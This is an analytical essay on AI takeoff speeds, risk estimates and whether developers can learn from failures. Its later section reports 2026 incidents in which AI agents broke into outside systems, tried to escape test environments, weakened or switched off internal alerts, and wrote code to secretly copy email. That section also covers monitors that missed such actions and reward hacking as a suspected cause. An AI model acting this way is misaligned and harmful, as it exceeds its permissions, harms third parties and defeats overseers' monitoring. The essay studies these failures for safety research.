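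Small returns to self-improvement most weaken the fifth premise, that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers almost everyone. Carlsmith thinks people may well contain a series of increasingly serious failures, and that the worst ones could lead to recalls, new laws or international bans. He also points out that an AI can outperform the best individual workers without outperforming the best human organisations, which would have AI of their own. All of this is easier if people have years between failures.

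The premise could still be true after a slow takeoff if safe systems remained more expensive or less capable than unsafe ones, because cautious developers would then fall behind reckless ones. It also doesn't require a single AI to rule the world. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees have no say in what happens to the planet, even though no single person or country controls it.

His final premise is that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it would drastically reduce how good humanity's future could be. This is a value judgement and does not depend on the returns to self-improvement.

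### Sudden jumps from other causes

A sudden jump in capability is possible even if the returns to self-improvement are small. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion rely on AI increasing the effort that goes into AI research. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) instead predicts a jump because someone will discover a better way for machines to learn, which will make that research much easier.

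Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He believes the cortex uses more or less one learning algorithm for language, mathematics and engineering, and nobody knows how it works. He guesses that if researchers discovered a similar algorithm, they could train a human-level system on about one consumer graphics card. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might then take at most 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, which estimates that the same step would take millions of person-years, most of them supplied by AI.

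Byrnes expects so little remaining work because of how a brain-like system would learn. Language models quickly acquire human knowledge by imitating text, but it is unclear how to take them far beyond it. A brain-like system would have to work most things out for itself, so it would look unimpressive until late in its development. Once it could reach human level that way, it could probably keep going. Byrnes puts the whole transition at two years or less. Self-improvement might shorten the end of it, but he doesn't think that would matter much.

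Christiano's point that investors would pay for weaker versions first applies here too, and Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare. But simple ideas can be hard to find. For example, people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives another reason to expect continuity. Companies will turn to new methods when language models stop improving, so a new method will most likely take over where language models stopped and progress at the same rate. But Alexander thinks a new method could spread quickly. Most of the five years between the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and companies already have the chips to do that.

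The brain shows that a better learning algorithm exists, but not that it would run on one graphics card or that the last step would be short. Byrnes acknowledges that these numbers are guesses, and he doesn't argue for his belief that language models will never reach superintelligence. Still, estimates of how much Anthropic's models speed up research on similar models can't refute his argument, because it concerns a method that nobody has found.

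Computing power could also cause a jump in AI capabilities. If many chips already exist when someone finds the right algorithm, its owners can immediately run it at enormous scale. Bostrom called this a hardware overhang, and Carlsmith cites it as a case of fast takeoff without feedback loops. A developer could also make one training run much larger than the last. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so if a government pooled several companies' chips for a run twenty times larger, it would get about two years of growth at once.

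### Misuse and concentration of power

A group that wants to make a biological weapon needs an AI that is good enough at biology, but the AI doesn't have to be better than everyone else's or to have improved suddenly. The speed of AI progress does affect how ready the defenders are. Suppose that three years would normally pass between the first models that can help with part of the work and the first that can help with all of it. If AI progress became ten times as fast, hospitals and vaccine makers would have less than four months to prepare.

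Rulers have always needed soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI could replace many of them and also predict and prevent protests. This danger depends on capability too. An existing government could automate its security forces one department at a time, without any lead over other countries. A company or small faction trying to overthrow a government would need much better AI than the government had, so its chances depend far more on a large lead, and therefore on high returns to AI research.

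### Would slow change let institutions adapt?

If AI develops slowly, people might respond to its early harms by restraining it, as societies have done with other technologies. Carlsmith mentions that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that ethical objections have prevented human cloning.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in accounts of gradual catastrophe, feedback only makes things worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The paper criticises Kulveit and colleagues on these grounds, along with a scenario by Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, surveillance, security failures and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses.

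The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They expect people to resist, but think the resistance will fail because companies can use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. However, they say little about what happens if resistance partly succeeds. Jedlička doesn't find the prospect of resistance entirely reassuring either, and thinks fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the AI arrives.

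Slow harms can also be harder to notice than sudden ones. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may not see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to do more. Some corrections may only hide the problem. Carlsmith's example is penalising an AI for lying, which could teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect.

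The harm may be irreversible by the time it is obvious. Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, that once people had delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AIs could stop them from trying. Gradual loss of control might also lead to a sudden catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this risk as non-linear, because small disruptions can weaken society until a single event brings about a catastrophe.

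Climate change shows that people can fail to fix a problem despite a long warning. Carlsmith notes that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were approaching a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse. AI seems more like fossil fuels than cloning, because countries that gave it up would lose money and military strength. Extra time would therefore help most if people acted before they depended on AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking early signs of dependence, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

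| Risk model | High capability? | Large lead? | Sudden jump? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic argument | Yes, far beyond human | Yes | Usually, through self-improvement |
| Christiano: measurable targets | Yes, beyond what people can check | No | No |
| Christiano: correlated failure | Yes, enough to evade monitoring | No | No, though the failure itself is sudden |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes, better and cheaper than people at most work | No | No |
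| Many human-level copies | Roughly human level | No, if AIs from different developers cooperate | No, though the number of copies can jump |
| Carlsmith's argument | Yes, at tasks that bring power | No | No |
| Byrnes's new learning method | Yes, far beyond human | Yes, as a result of the jump | Yes, without self-improvement |
| Biological misuse | Only in the relevant science | No | No |
| Government automates its security forces | Enough to replace most of them | No | No |
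| Company or faction seizes power | Yes | Yes | No, but it would help |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms | No | No | No |

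## How much do risk estimates change with the assumed returns?

Evidence about self-improvement should change some estimates of AI risk a lot and others hardly at all, because most estimates combine dangers that need a fast takeoff with dangers that don't. For example, suppose someone thinks the probability of a catastrophe is 0.4 if takeoff is fast and 0.1 if it is slow, and the probability of a fast takeoff is 0.3. The total risk is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19. If they raise the probability of a fast takeoff to 0.6, the total rises to 0.28.

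The two conditional probabilities, 0.4 and 0.1, differ by 0.3, so every ten percentage points added to the chance of fast takeoff add three percentage points of risk. The table compares this person with two other invented people whose conditional probabilities are much closer together.

| | Risk if takeoff is fast | Risk if takeoff is slow | Total if fast takeoff has probability 0.3 | Total if it has probability 0.6 |
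|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks speed matters a lot | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Expects catastrophe either way | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Expects safety either way | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.016 |

Yudkowsky, who expects everyone to die even after a slow takeoff, belongs near the second row. For the person in the third row, the risk rises by almost a quarter, but that is only 0.3 percentage points.

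### Is takeoff speed behind most of the disagreement?

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra observes that even people who aren't very worried about AI often now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most mental work, within ten years. She suspects they also expect it to change the physical world very slowly. To compare views, she imagines that in 2028 AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year.

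On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology barely changes, and then, within months, weeks or days, produces inventions that would have taken people centuries. On what Cotra calls the slow view, the feedback loop must also include robots and chip factories, so the same transformation takes years. She suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will speed up research modestly or merely keep it from slowing down.

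Cotra writes that "this one parameter underlies a huge range of disagreements," including those over whether the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether misaligned AI could drive humanity extinct, and whether people should try to slow AI down.

Her claim is most convincing for strategic advantage. The leader can probably dominate everyone else if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology, but probably can't if it remains a six-month lead in weapons. Almost anyone should therefore assign a much higher probability to dominance in the first case than in the second.

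The risk of extinction depends less clearly on speed. Cotra describes an AI that can easily create a plague and then use self-replicating machines to keep itself running without people. Such an AI would be deadly however slowly it arrived, although slower progress might give people time to build defences. Someone who doubts that the defences would ever be good enough would therefore give similar risk estimates for fast and slow progress. Speed also affects what a delay would achieve. Cotra would like people to have a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they face the technology of 2200, but they would not need a pause for that if technology kept advancing at its old pace.

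Cotra's parameter is also much broader than the returns to self-improvement. A large workforce of human-level AI scientists could speed up materials research without making AI any better, and a superintelligence might still have to wait for slow experiments. Sceptics who expect no takeoff often doubt that AI will ever become that powerful, so their low risk estimates may reflect that doubt rather than a belief that AI will improve slowly.

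### What happens when forecasters assume the same acceleration?

If the pace of AI progress explained most of the disagreement about risk, people who assumed the same pace should come close to agreeing. METR (2025) offers a small test of this, a pilot survey of 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, run with the Forecasting Research Institute. As mentioned earlier, the experts gave a median estimate of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. These were estimates of the chance that, at some point before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

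When the two groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, their medians moved closer, to 20.5% and 18%. Assuming that AI had beaten people on day-long research tasks made little difference, partly because many participants already expected this by 2027. Assuming that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the expert group thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

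Participants also estimated the chances of four extreme events. These included disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year, which stood in for very fast growth or collapse. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. METR also asked both groups to assume that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. Both groups' estimates rose significantly and in similar proportion, but the gap did not close.

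The same proportional increase can mean very different absolute increases in risk. If an expert's estimate doubled from 20% to 40%, the risk would rise by 20 percentage points, while a superforecaster's estimate that doubled from 0.4% to 0.8% would rise by only 0.4 points. Someone who held both superforecaster medians, an 8% chance of acceleration and a 0.5% chance of an extreme event, could consistently give the event a probability of at most about 6% if acceleration happened. If this person raised the chance of acceleration to 50% and changed nothing else, the total risk would be at most about 3%.

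These results count against the idea that the pace of AI progress is the main source of disagreement, but Cotra could reply that she means the pace of progress in the physical world. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. Superforecasters were divided on whether it implied AGI, and doubted that AGI would have such effects because of physical barriers and human intervention. The two groups could therefore assume the same acceleration in software and still imagine very different rates of progress in the physical world.

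The study is only suggestive because it had just 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude, and its expert group wasn't a representative sample of AI researchers. Participants also weren't asked about a permanent loss of human control, and a sharp rise in energy use could be a sign of prosperity. The survey's figures therefore can't replace the invented 0.4 and 0.1 in the first example. Replacing those would require describing a fast and a slow takeoff to participants and asking for the probability of the same catastrophe in each.

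### What AI researchers fear from automated research

Interviews give some idea of why researchers might worry without expecting an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered 14 core questions about how AI might automate AI research, whether companies would release such systems, and what the risks and remedies were.

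Twenty of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Sixteen raised doubts that technical constraints would allow explosive growth, so at least 11 expressed both views. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

The most common worry, raised in 18 interviews, was that automated research would amplify other AI risks. A researcher at a non-profit said, "It just speeds up other threat models." In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six raised the concentration of power. The first two worries would apply even without an intelligence explosion, since a single lasting increase in the speed of research would be enough to cause both problems.

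Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers had seen rapid progress firsthand, but several participants noted that people who already believe in rapid progress tend to join these companies, and that the companies need to impress investors. Academics also faced pressure, and one said that raising the subject could get a researcher "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

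AI researchers in general are probably less worried than the people interviewed. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found through personal contacts and by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement. They also defined the systems broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models, so someone could call the risk severe while picturing something far short of an explosion. They did not ask for probabilities. The interviews show that worry about automated research and belief in an explosion often do not occur together, but not how much a change in one would affect the other.

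### How takeoff models respond to their inputs

Takeoff models let researchers change one assumption at a time. Davidson's compute-centric model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty smaller ones. In his simulations, the takeoff described earlier, in which AI goes from 20% to 100% of the world's mental work, lasts about three years. Without AI's help with research, it would last about 2.5 times as long, or seven to eight years. That would still be quick by historical standards, because spending would keep growing and chips and algorithms would keep improving.

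Assumptions unrelated to the returns can matter as much. Davidson's middle estimate was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ computing operations. When he lowered it to 10³¹, his estimated chance of a takeoff in under a year rose from about 25% to about 40%. One reason is that companies reaching AGI early could still expand their training runs quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips.

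In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes changing the settings of Davidson's model to remove the explosion. It disappeared when he assumed either that extra AI researchers working in parallel add almost nothing, or that AI labour can hardly replace anything else research needs. He thought neither assumption matched observations of real economies, though he allowed that 100 million AI researchers might run into unprecedented bottlenecks. The explosion also disappeared under the model's "conservative" preset, even after he returned both settings to normal, and no single obvious parameter was responsible. Several moderately pessimistic assumptions together might therefore prevent an explosion that none of them would prevent alone.

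Davidson and Houlden built another model at Forethought, which covers an explosion in software alone. One input is how far efficiency can rise before it reaches a physical limit. Davidson interviewed people about how far AI could surpass the brain's efficiency, and later accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range he had simulated. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

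In the growth equation from earlier, the importance of the limit on efficiency gains depends on r, the exponent that decides whether progress accelerates. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If r is 1.5, a thousandfold improvement takes 3.3 years and a further thousandfold takes only about five weeks. Raising the limit from a thousandfold to a millionfold would therefore change the outcome enormously but add only those five weeks. If r is 1, the second thousandfold would take another ten years, so raising the limit could make almost no difference.

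The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, puts more weight on research taste. It follows AI from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, which it defines as AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. Better research taste gets more progress out of each experiment, but good ideas for experiments become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh that difficulty, progress keeps accelerating even without more chips. The simulations range from takeoffs that last months to explosions that lose momentum until the company gets more computing power.

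Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used the model to estimate a 26% chance of superintelligence following fully automated coding within a year, and a 43% chance of it following within three years. He then raised the one-year estimate to 30% and the three-year estimate to 60%, the latter mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with automating the wider economy. Lifland thinks this help could bring superintelligence within three years even if better research taste couldn't sustain an acceleration by itself.

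In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project updated its forecasting model to include the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software. This made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely, in line with Ord's argument about generation times. The forecasters disagree about how quickly AI's research taste improves. On the model's scale, Lifland's middle estimate is 2.3, Brendan Halstead's is 2.69 and Daniel Kokotajlo's is 3. Lifland raised his from 2.1 after he saw early results from a new test of research taste.

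| Model | What changes | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI stops helping with research | Takeoff takes about 2.5 times as long |
| Davidson | Compute needed to train AGI falls from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ operations | Chance of takeoff in under three years rises from 50% to 70% |
| Davidson | Takeoff means going from 20% to 100% of AI research, not of all mental work | Chance of takeoff in under a year falls from 25% to 10% |
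| AI Futures Project | Lifland adjusts for factors outside the model, mainly automated chip production and a more automated economy | Chance of superintelligence within three years of automated coding rises from 43% to 60% |

For the person in the first example, whose gap was 0.3, the probability changes in the table would move the total risk by 4.5 to 6 percentage points. That isn't trivial, but it is much smaller than the disagreement between METR's experts and superforecasters about what acceleration would lead to. One of the changes comes only from defining the start of takeoff differently, so it shouldn't affect anyone's risk estimate, provided the conditional probabilities use the same definition.

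Dates can be even more sensitive than takeoff speeds. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures model because a single parameter could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The parameter describes whether it gets easier or harder to double the length of tasks AI can complete. The 2026 update gives most weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers, for which this question matters much less. It also includes two other methods, based on task length and company revenue, and all three produced similar dates.

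Their agreement is only modest evidence, since the same few people chose the parameters for all three. Those people tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they acknowledge that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Alexander had a similar worry about AI timeline models. If forecasters revise their inputs whenever an answer looks absurd, the model's output may reflect what people around them already believe.

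### Why changing the returns alone misleads

Sensitivity tests like the first example change the probability of a fast takeoff and hold everything else fixed. But the returns to self-improvement also affect when powerful AI arrives, how many companies and countries have it, and what governments do about it. These changes could affect how dangerous a slow takeoff would be, as well as how likely it is.

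The AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast for fully automated coding by several years when it lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Cotra notes that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect fully automated science to arrive later. A delay would give safety researchers more time, but it would also give companies more time to buy chips. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, companies would have about 1,000 times as much after a five-year delay. If the delay came from a missing algorithm, the hardware overhang would then be much larger.

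Large returns can also make takeoff more gradual. If AI already helps a lot with research while it is still well below human level, progress speeds up earlier and the final stretch is less abrupt. Alexander points out that AI in such a "slow" takeoff is more capable at every stage than in a sudden one that reaches human level at the same time. A gradual takeoff may therefore give people less time before the first dangerous systems appear.

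How many actors hold power depends on which feedback loop is strong. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that an explosion in software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while one that also needed new chips and factories would spread it across many countries and industries. If the returns to software research are small but AI can still speed up the whole chain of production, a single company is less likely to take over, but Carlsmith's worry about careless developers becomes more serious.

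Governments might react strongly to an acceleration they can see, but hardly at all to one that companies keep secret. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to use AI that could greatly speed up research only internally, and a fifth expected a public release. In seven interviews, participants suggested that governments might prevent such secrecy, and one thought the FBI would raid the company. The latest AI Futures forecasts exclude all such reactions because they assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible.

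In the invented example, suppose new evidence of small returns lowers the probability of a fast takeoff from 0.6 to 0.3. If nothing else changes, the total risk falls from 0.28 to 0.19. But if slower progress lets many more developers build dangerous systems, and the risk in a slow takeoff doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the total falls only to 0.26. If governments instead use the extra time to halve the risk in a slow takeoff from 0.1 to 0.05, the total falls to about 0.16.

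## Can developers learn from failures while AI improves quickly?

Extra time lowers the risk only if people use it to learn, and alignment strategies differ on whether they can. One strategy is to work out how to give a very capable AI safe goals before anyone builds it. Researchers who favor this expect weaker systems to appear too late, or too briefly, for them to learn much from those systems. The other strategy is iteration, in which developers build a system, see how it goes wrong, fix it and apply the lesson to the next one.

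Suppose developers need six months to find, understand and fix one kind of failure. If AI takes ten years to go from human-level research to far beyond it, they can complete twenty of these rounds in sequence. If it takes one year, they can complete two, and if it takes three months, they can't finish one.

### Who does the work, and on what

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that takeoff speed also determines who will do most alignment research. In a fast takeoff, he wrote, the danger of AI taking over never becomes much more obvious than it is now, so people who already fear a catastrophe would have to do most of the research. They could treat alignment like any other technical field and simply try to solve the problem.

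In a slow takeoff, many parts of the alignment problem would show up early, in systems that couldn't cause a catastrophe. A company whose AI deceives customers has a commercial reason to fix the deception, and might assign hundreds of engineers to it. The people in charge of aligning the dangerous systems would mostly be industry researchers who had never been especially worried about extinction. Anyone starting early should look for work that these researchers won't do in time, which requires predicting who will notice which problems, and when.

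Shlegeris changed his mind about several research proposals for this reason. In one, called debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges between them. He came to think companies would try simple versions of such methods anyway, since they would already be using AI to answer questions. Early research on debate is then most useful if it finds where the method stops working.

A response to his post questioned how much of industry's work would carry over. Developers might correct a self-driving car's behaviour with a thousand separate patches, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs. Neither the patches nor the habit of patching would help much with an AI that could outwit its developers. The amount companies spend on fixing AI failures is therefore a poor measure of progress on alignment.

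### Hidden problems and slow research

Another critic replied that training may hide problems instead of removing them, a worry Carlsmith shares. The critic gave the example of Facebook's news feed. Users disliked clickbait, so the company had a reason to change what it measured. But someone who sees only opinions they agree with may be happy with their feed. Companies keep working until the complaints stop, which can leave the AI looking safer than it is.

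Shlegeris expected people to notice mild misalignment in products they used every day, and thought small AI disasters would make the larger risk more obvious. Such visible failures might convince the public that AI is dangerous while developers were still wrong about which dangers they had fixed. A slower takeoff would give outside auditors more time to look for hidden faults, but it wouldn't change the incentive to hide them.

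Some research also takes months or years no matter how quickly AI improves. If a takeoff lasts four years and the necessary safety research takes five, the research has to start before the takeoff does. More researchers may not help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Ten three-month experiments run in sequence take two and a half years however many people work on them. Everyone able to build a dangerous system must also learn and accept the results, and acceptance can be slow, as it was for plate tectonics, which scientists took decades to accept.

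In a later exchange with Shlegeris, Yudkowsky raised the more basic objection that developers can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to kill them, and must then rely on those methods with AI that is strong enough. He compared this to raising a dragon in a city. Whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, the lessons learned while it was young have to work the first time it is able to burn the city down. He imagined 24 relevant things changing between the safe period and the dangerous one. Developers notice early signs of 12 and anticipate another 6, but the remaining 6 surprise them, and a third of their solutions fail.

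Shlegeris agreed that the risk can't be zero but saw no reason to assume the methods would probably fail. He distinguished the level of ability at which AIs start plotting against people from the level at which they would succeed. If AIs start plotting well before they could succeed, developers can study the plotting in weak systems. If they start well after that point, developers will have very capable AIs that aren't plotting and can help. The worst case is when the two levels are close together. Faster progress shortens the time between them even if the gap in ability stays the same.

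Developers could also use several safeguards, so that one failure wouldn't be fatal. Three independent safeguards that each had a one-third chance of failing would all fail only about 4% of the time. But one unforeseen change might defeat all three.

### What iteration requires

Learning from failures works only if four conditions hold, and faster progress affects each of them differently.

| Condition | What faster progress makes harder | What can go wrong at any speed |
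|---|---|---|
| Failures appear in weak systems | Weak systems exist only briefly before stronger ones replace them | Some failures appear only when an AI is able to succeed |
| People notice them | Reviewers have more systems and training tasks to check | The AI hides the failure, or tests don't resemble real use |
| People find the right cause | A new generation arrives before the investigation ends | Nobody has the tools to find the cause |
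| The fix works in stronger systems | Each fix has to survive a larger jump in ability | A stronger AI can tell tests from real opportunities |

### The incidents of 2026

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable failure that shows people a danger before it becomes catastrophic. AI companies had several in 2026, when their agents entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly during security tests. The table gives the dates for three of them.

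| Failure | Discovery | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January: an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gains access to outside systems | August, while Anthropic is collecting records for METR | Anthropic searches about 481 million records for similar cases |
| 11–13 July: OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Hugging Face discloses a breach on 16 July; OpenAI detects unusual activity on 19 July | OpenAI restricts its research systems and later pauses some training for two weeks |
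| 20 September: an OpenAI model in training gains limited internet access | Within 15 minutes | OpenAI stops the run about two and a half hours later and resumes training on 1 October |

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* and IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* give the July dates, and Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) gives the September response times. Other companies had similar failures. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

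These failures did appear early, in systems that couldn't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had already described milder forms of the same behaviour in its reports on earlier models. In the four incidents it assessed, its models didn't try to conceal evidence or pursue goals beyond their assigned task. The incidents are therefore a fairly easy test of iteration, and they are weak evidence of whether developers would catch an AI that waited for its chance.

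### Did anyone notice in time?

The delay between failure and discovery fell from seven months in the January case to eight days in July and minutes in September. This is encouraging, but the figures cover only failures that somebody found. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

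If Anthropic had found the January failure promptly instead of seven months later, it could probably have prevented the other three incidents it assessed, which involved later models. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a mistake had left the internet connection open. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a fifth incident from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design.

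Rapid development also made problems harder to notice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring the company was producing tasks for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged faulty tasks, but people had to review the flags and sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults.

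AI monitors may also share the mistakes of the AI they watch. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the records of Claude Mythos 5, which had repeatedly reasoned that the real internet was a simulation. The monitor accepted this reasoning and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers removed the reasoning but left the actions, it flagged about half. Agents can also interfere with monitoring directly. According to Vedomosti's *OpenAI начала обучать модели ИИ в офлайн-формате* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 October that agents had weakened or switched off its internal alerts during coding tasks.

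### Finding the cause and fixing it

Anthropic's first diagnosis was partly wrong. On 30 July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. Researchers then replayed parts of the Mythos 5 record with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. It conceded that it relied too much on what Claude said it believed, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

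The deeper cause is still unclear. Anthropic suspects reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing the task as intended. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 faulty tasks and put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models ever did. The experiment shows that faulty training can produce this behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents. METR has begun an independent investigation that will last at least eight weeks. Anthropic finished training three new models between July and October, so it could finish another before METR has an answer.

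The evidence that fixes carry over to later models is mixed. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did so in only 21% and 22% of runs, so the newer models did better than Mythos 5 but not better than its predecessors. The newer models tried to get out of their test environments less often, with Opus 5 trying in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none, compared with 56% for Opus 4.6.

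A model is correct when it decides a simulated test isn't real, so its behaviour in the test may not predict what it would do elsewhere. Anthropic also hadn't been tracking biased reasoning before it analysed the incidents, so the decline in such reasoning came from other changes to training. The decline is therefore better evidence for the general practice of removing faulty tasks than for learning from a particular disaster.

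Fixes can have side effects too. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written code that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran it. OpenAI isn't sure why, but thinks training meant to help models resist malicious instructions may have caused this.

### What the pauses achieved

After the July incident, OpenAI stopped some uses of its most capable models until it had better controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release and a longer hold on the largest planned training run. The company isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring. It estimated that this monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased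 models, and it paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. It also built a system that blocks escape attempts as they happen.

The September incident tested OpenAI's changes. The new monitoring worked, and a person started reviewing the alert within three minutes. But the automatic shutdown that should have followed did not happen. OpenAI's August procedure gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity, yet this run continued for about two and a half hours.

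OpenAI then paused training for 11 days. It moved training to stored copies of web pages and had its own AI agents try to break out of the new environment, which uncovered more flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood had verified this.

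Developers therefore learned from warning shots, mostly about how to contain AI agents. Engineers can isolate a computer in two weeks, but finding out why a model was willing to attack someone has taken months. OpenAI says it can't assume that alignment will keep pace with capabilities. The company expects to have to pause training again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

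Organisations that had not been attacked also learned from the Hugging Face incident. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) describes banks that studied it and then limited what their own agents could access and how long they could run. This is what Shlegeris's account of a slow takeoff would predict, since people with no special interest in AI catastrophe were working on part of the problem.

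Companies have less reason to learn from failures if doing so puts them behind competitors. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position. On 30 November, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. In September he had warned that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, developers have at most a year to learn enough from the July failure to build a fix that works on much stronger systems.

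### Would it be safer to reach takeoff sooner?

If developers learn most from powerful systems, it might make sense to reach those systems early and then progress slowly enough to study them. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents this argument, based on statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, though its writers don't fully accept it. "Short timelines" means that AGI arrives soon, and "continuous" means that its abilities grow without sudden jumps.

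According to this argument, a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, but takeoff probably wouldn't be slow after a long wait. Unused computing power could build up and allow a sudden jump. More companies might reach the frontier, including less cautious ones, making it harder for them to agree to slow down. The conclusion is that developers should give up some time before takeoff to gain time during it, when researchers can experiment on very capable systems and governments can see what they need to regulate.

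The value of this trade depends on how much more useful time during takeoff would be than time beforehand. One commenter guessed that waiting six months now would leave about three fewer months during takeoff. By that estimate, rushing makes sense if a month during takeoff is more useful than two months beforehand. Another commenter thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research, which would make those three months as useful as thirty months beforehand.

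Critics answered that a company can't choose a slow takeoff, because the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology. If unused chips are the main danger, using them early may prevent a jump in capabilities. But if takeoff is fast because the returns to self-improvement are high, using the chips early starts the feedback loop sooner without weakening it, and researchers lose time to prepare. Another critic suggested limiting chip production instead, since it relies on a fragile supply chain that a few countries could slow down.

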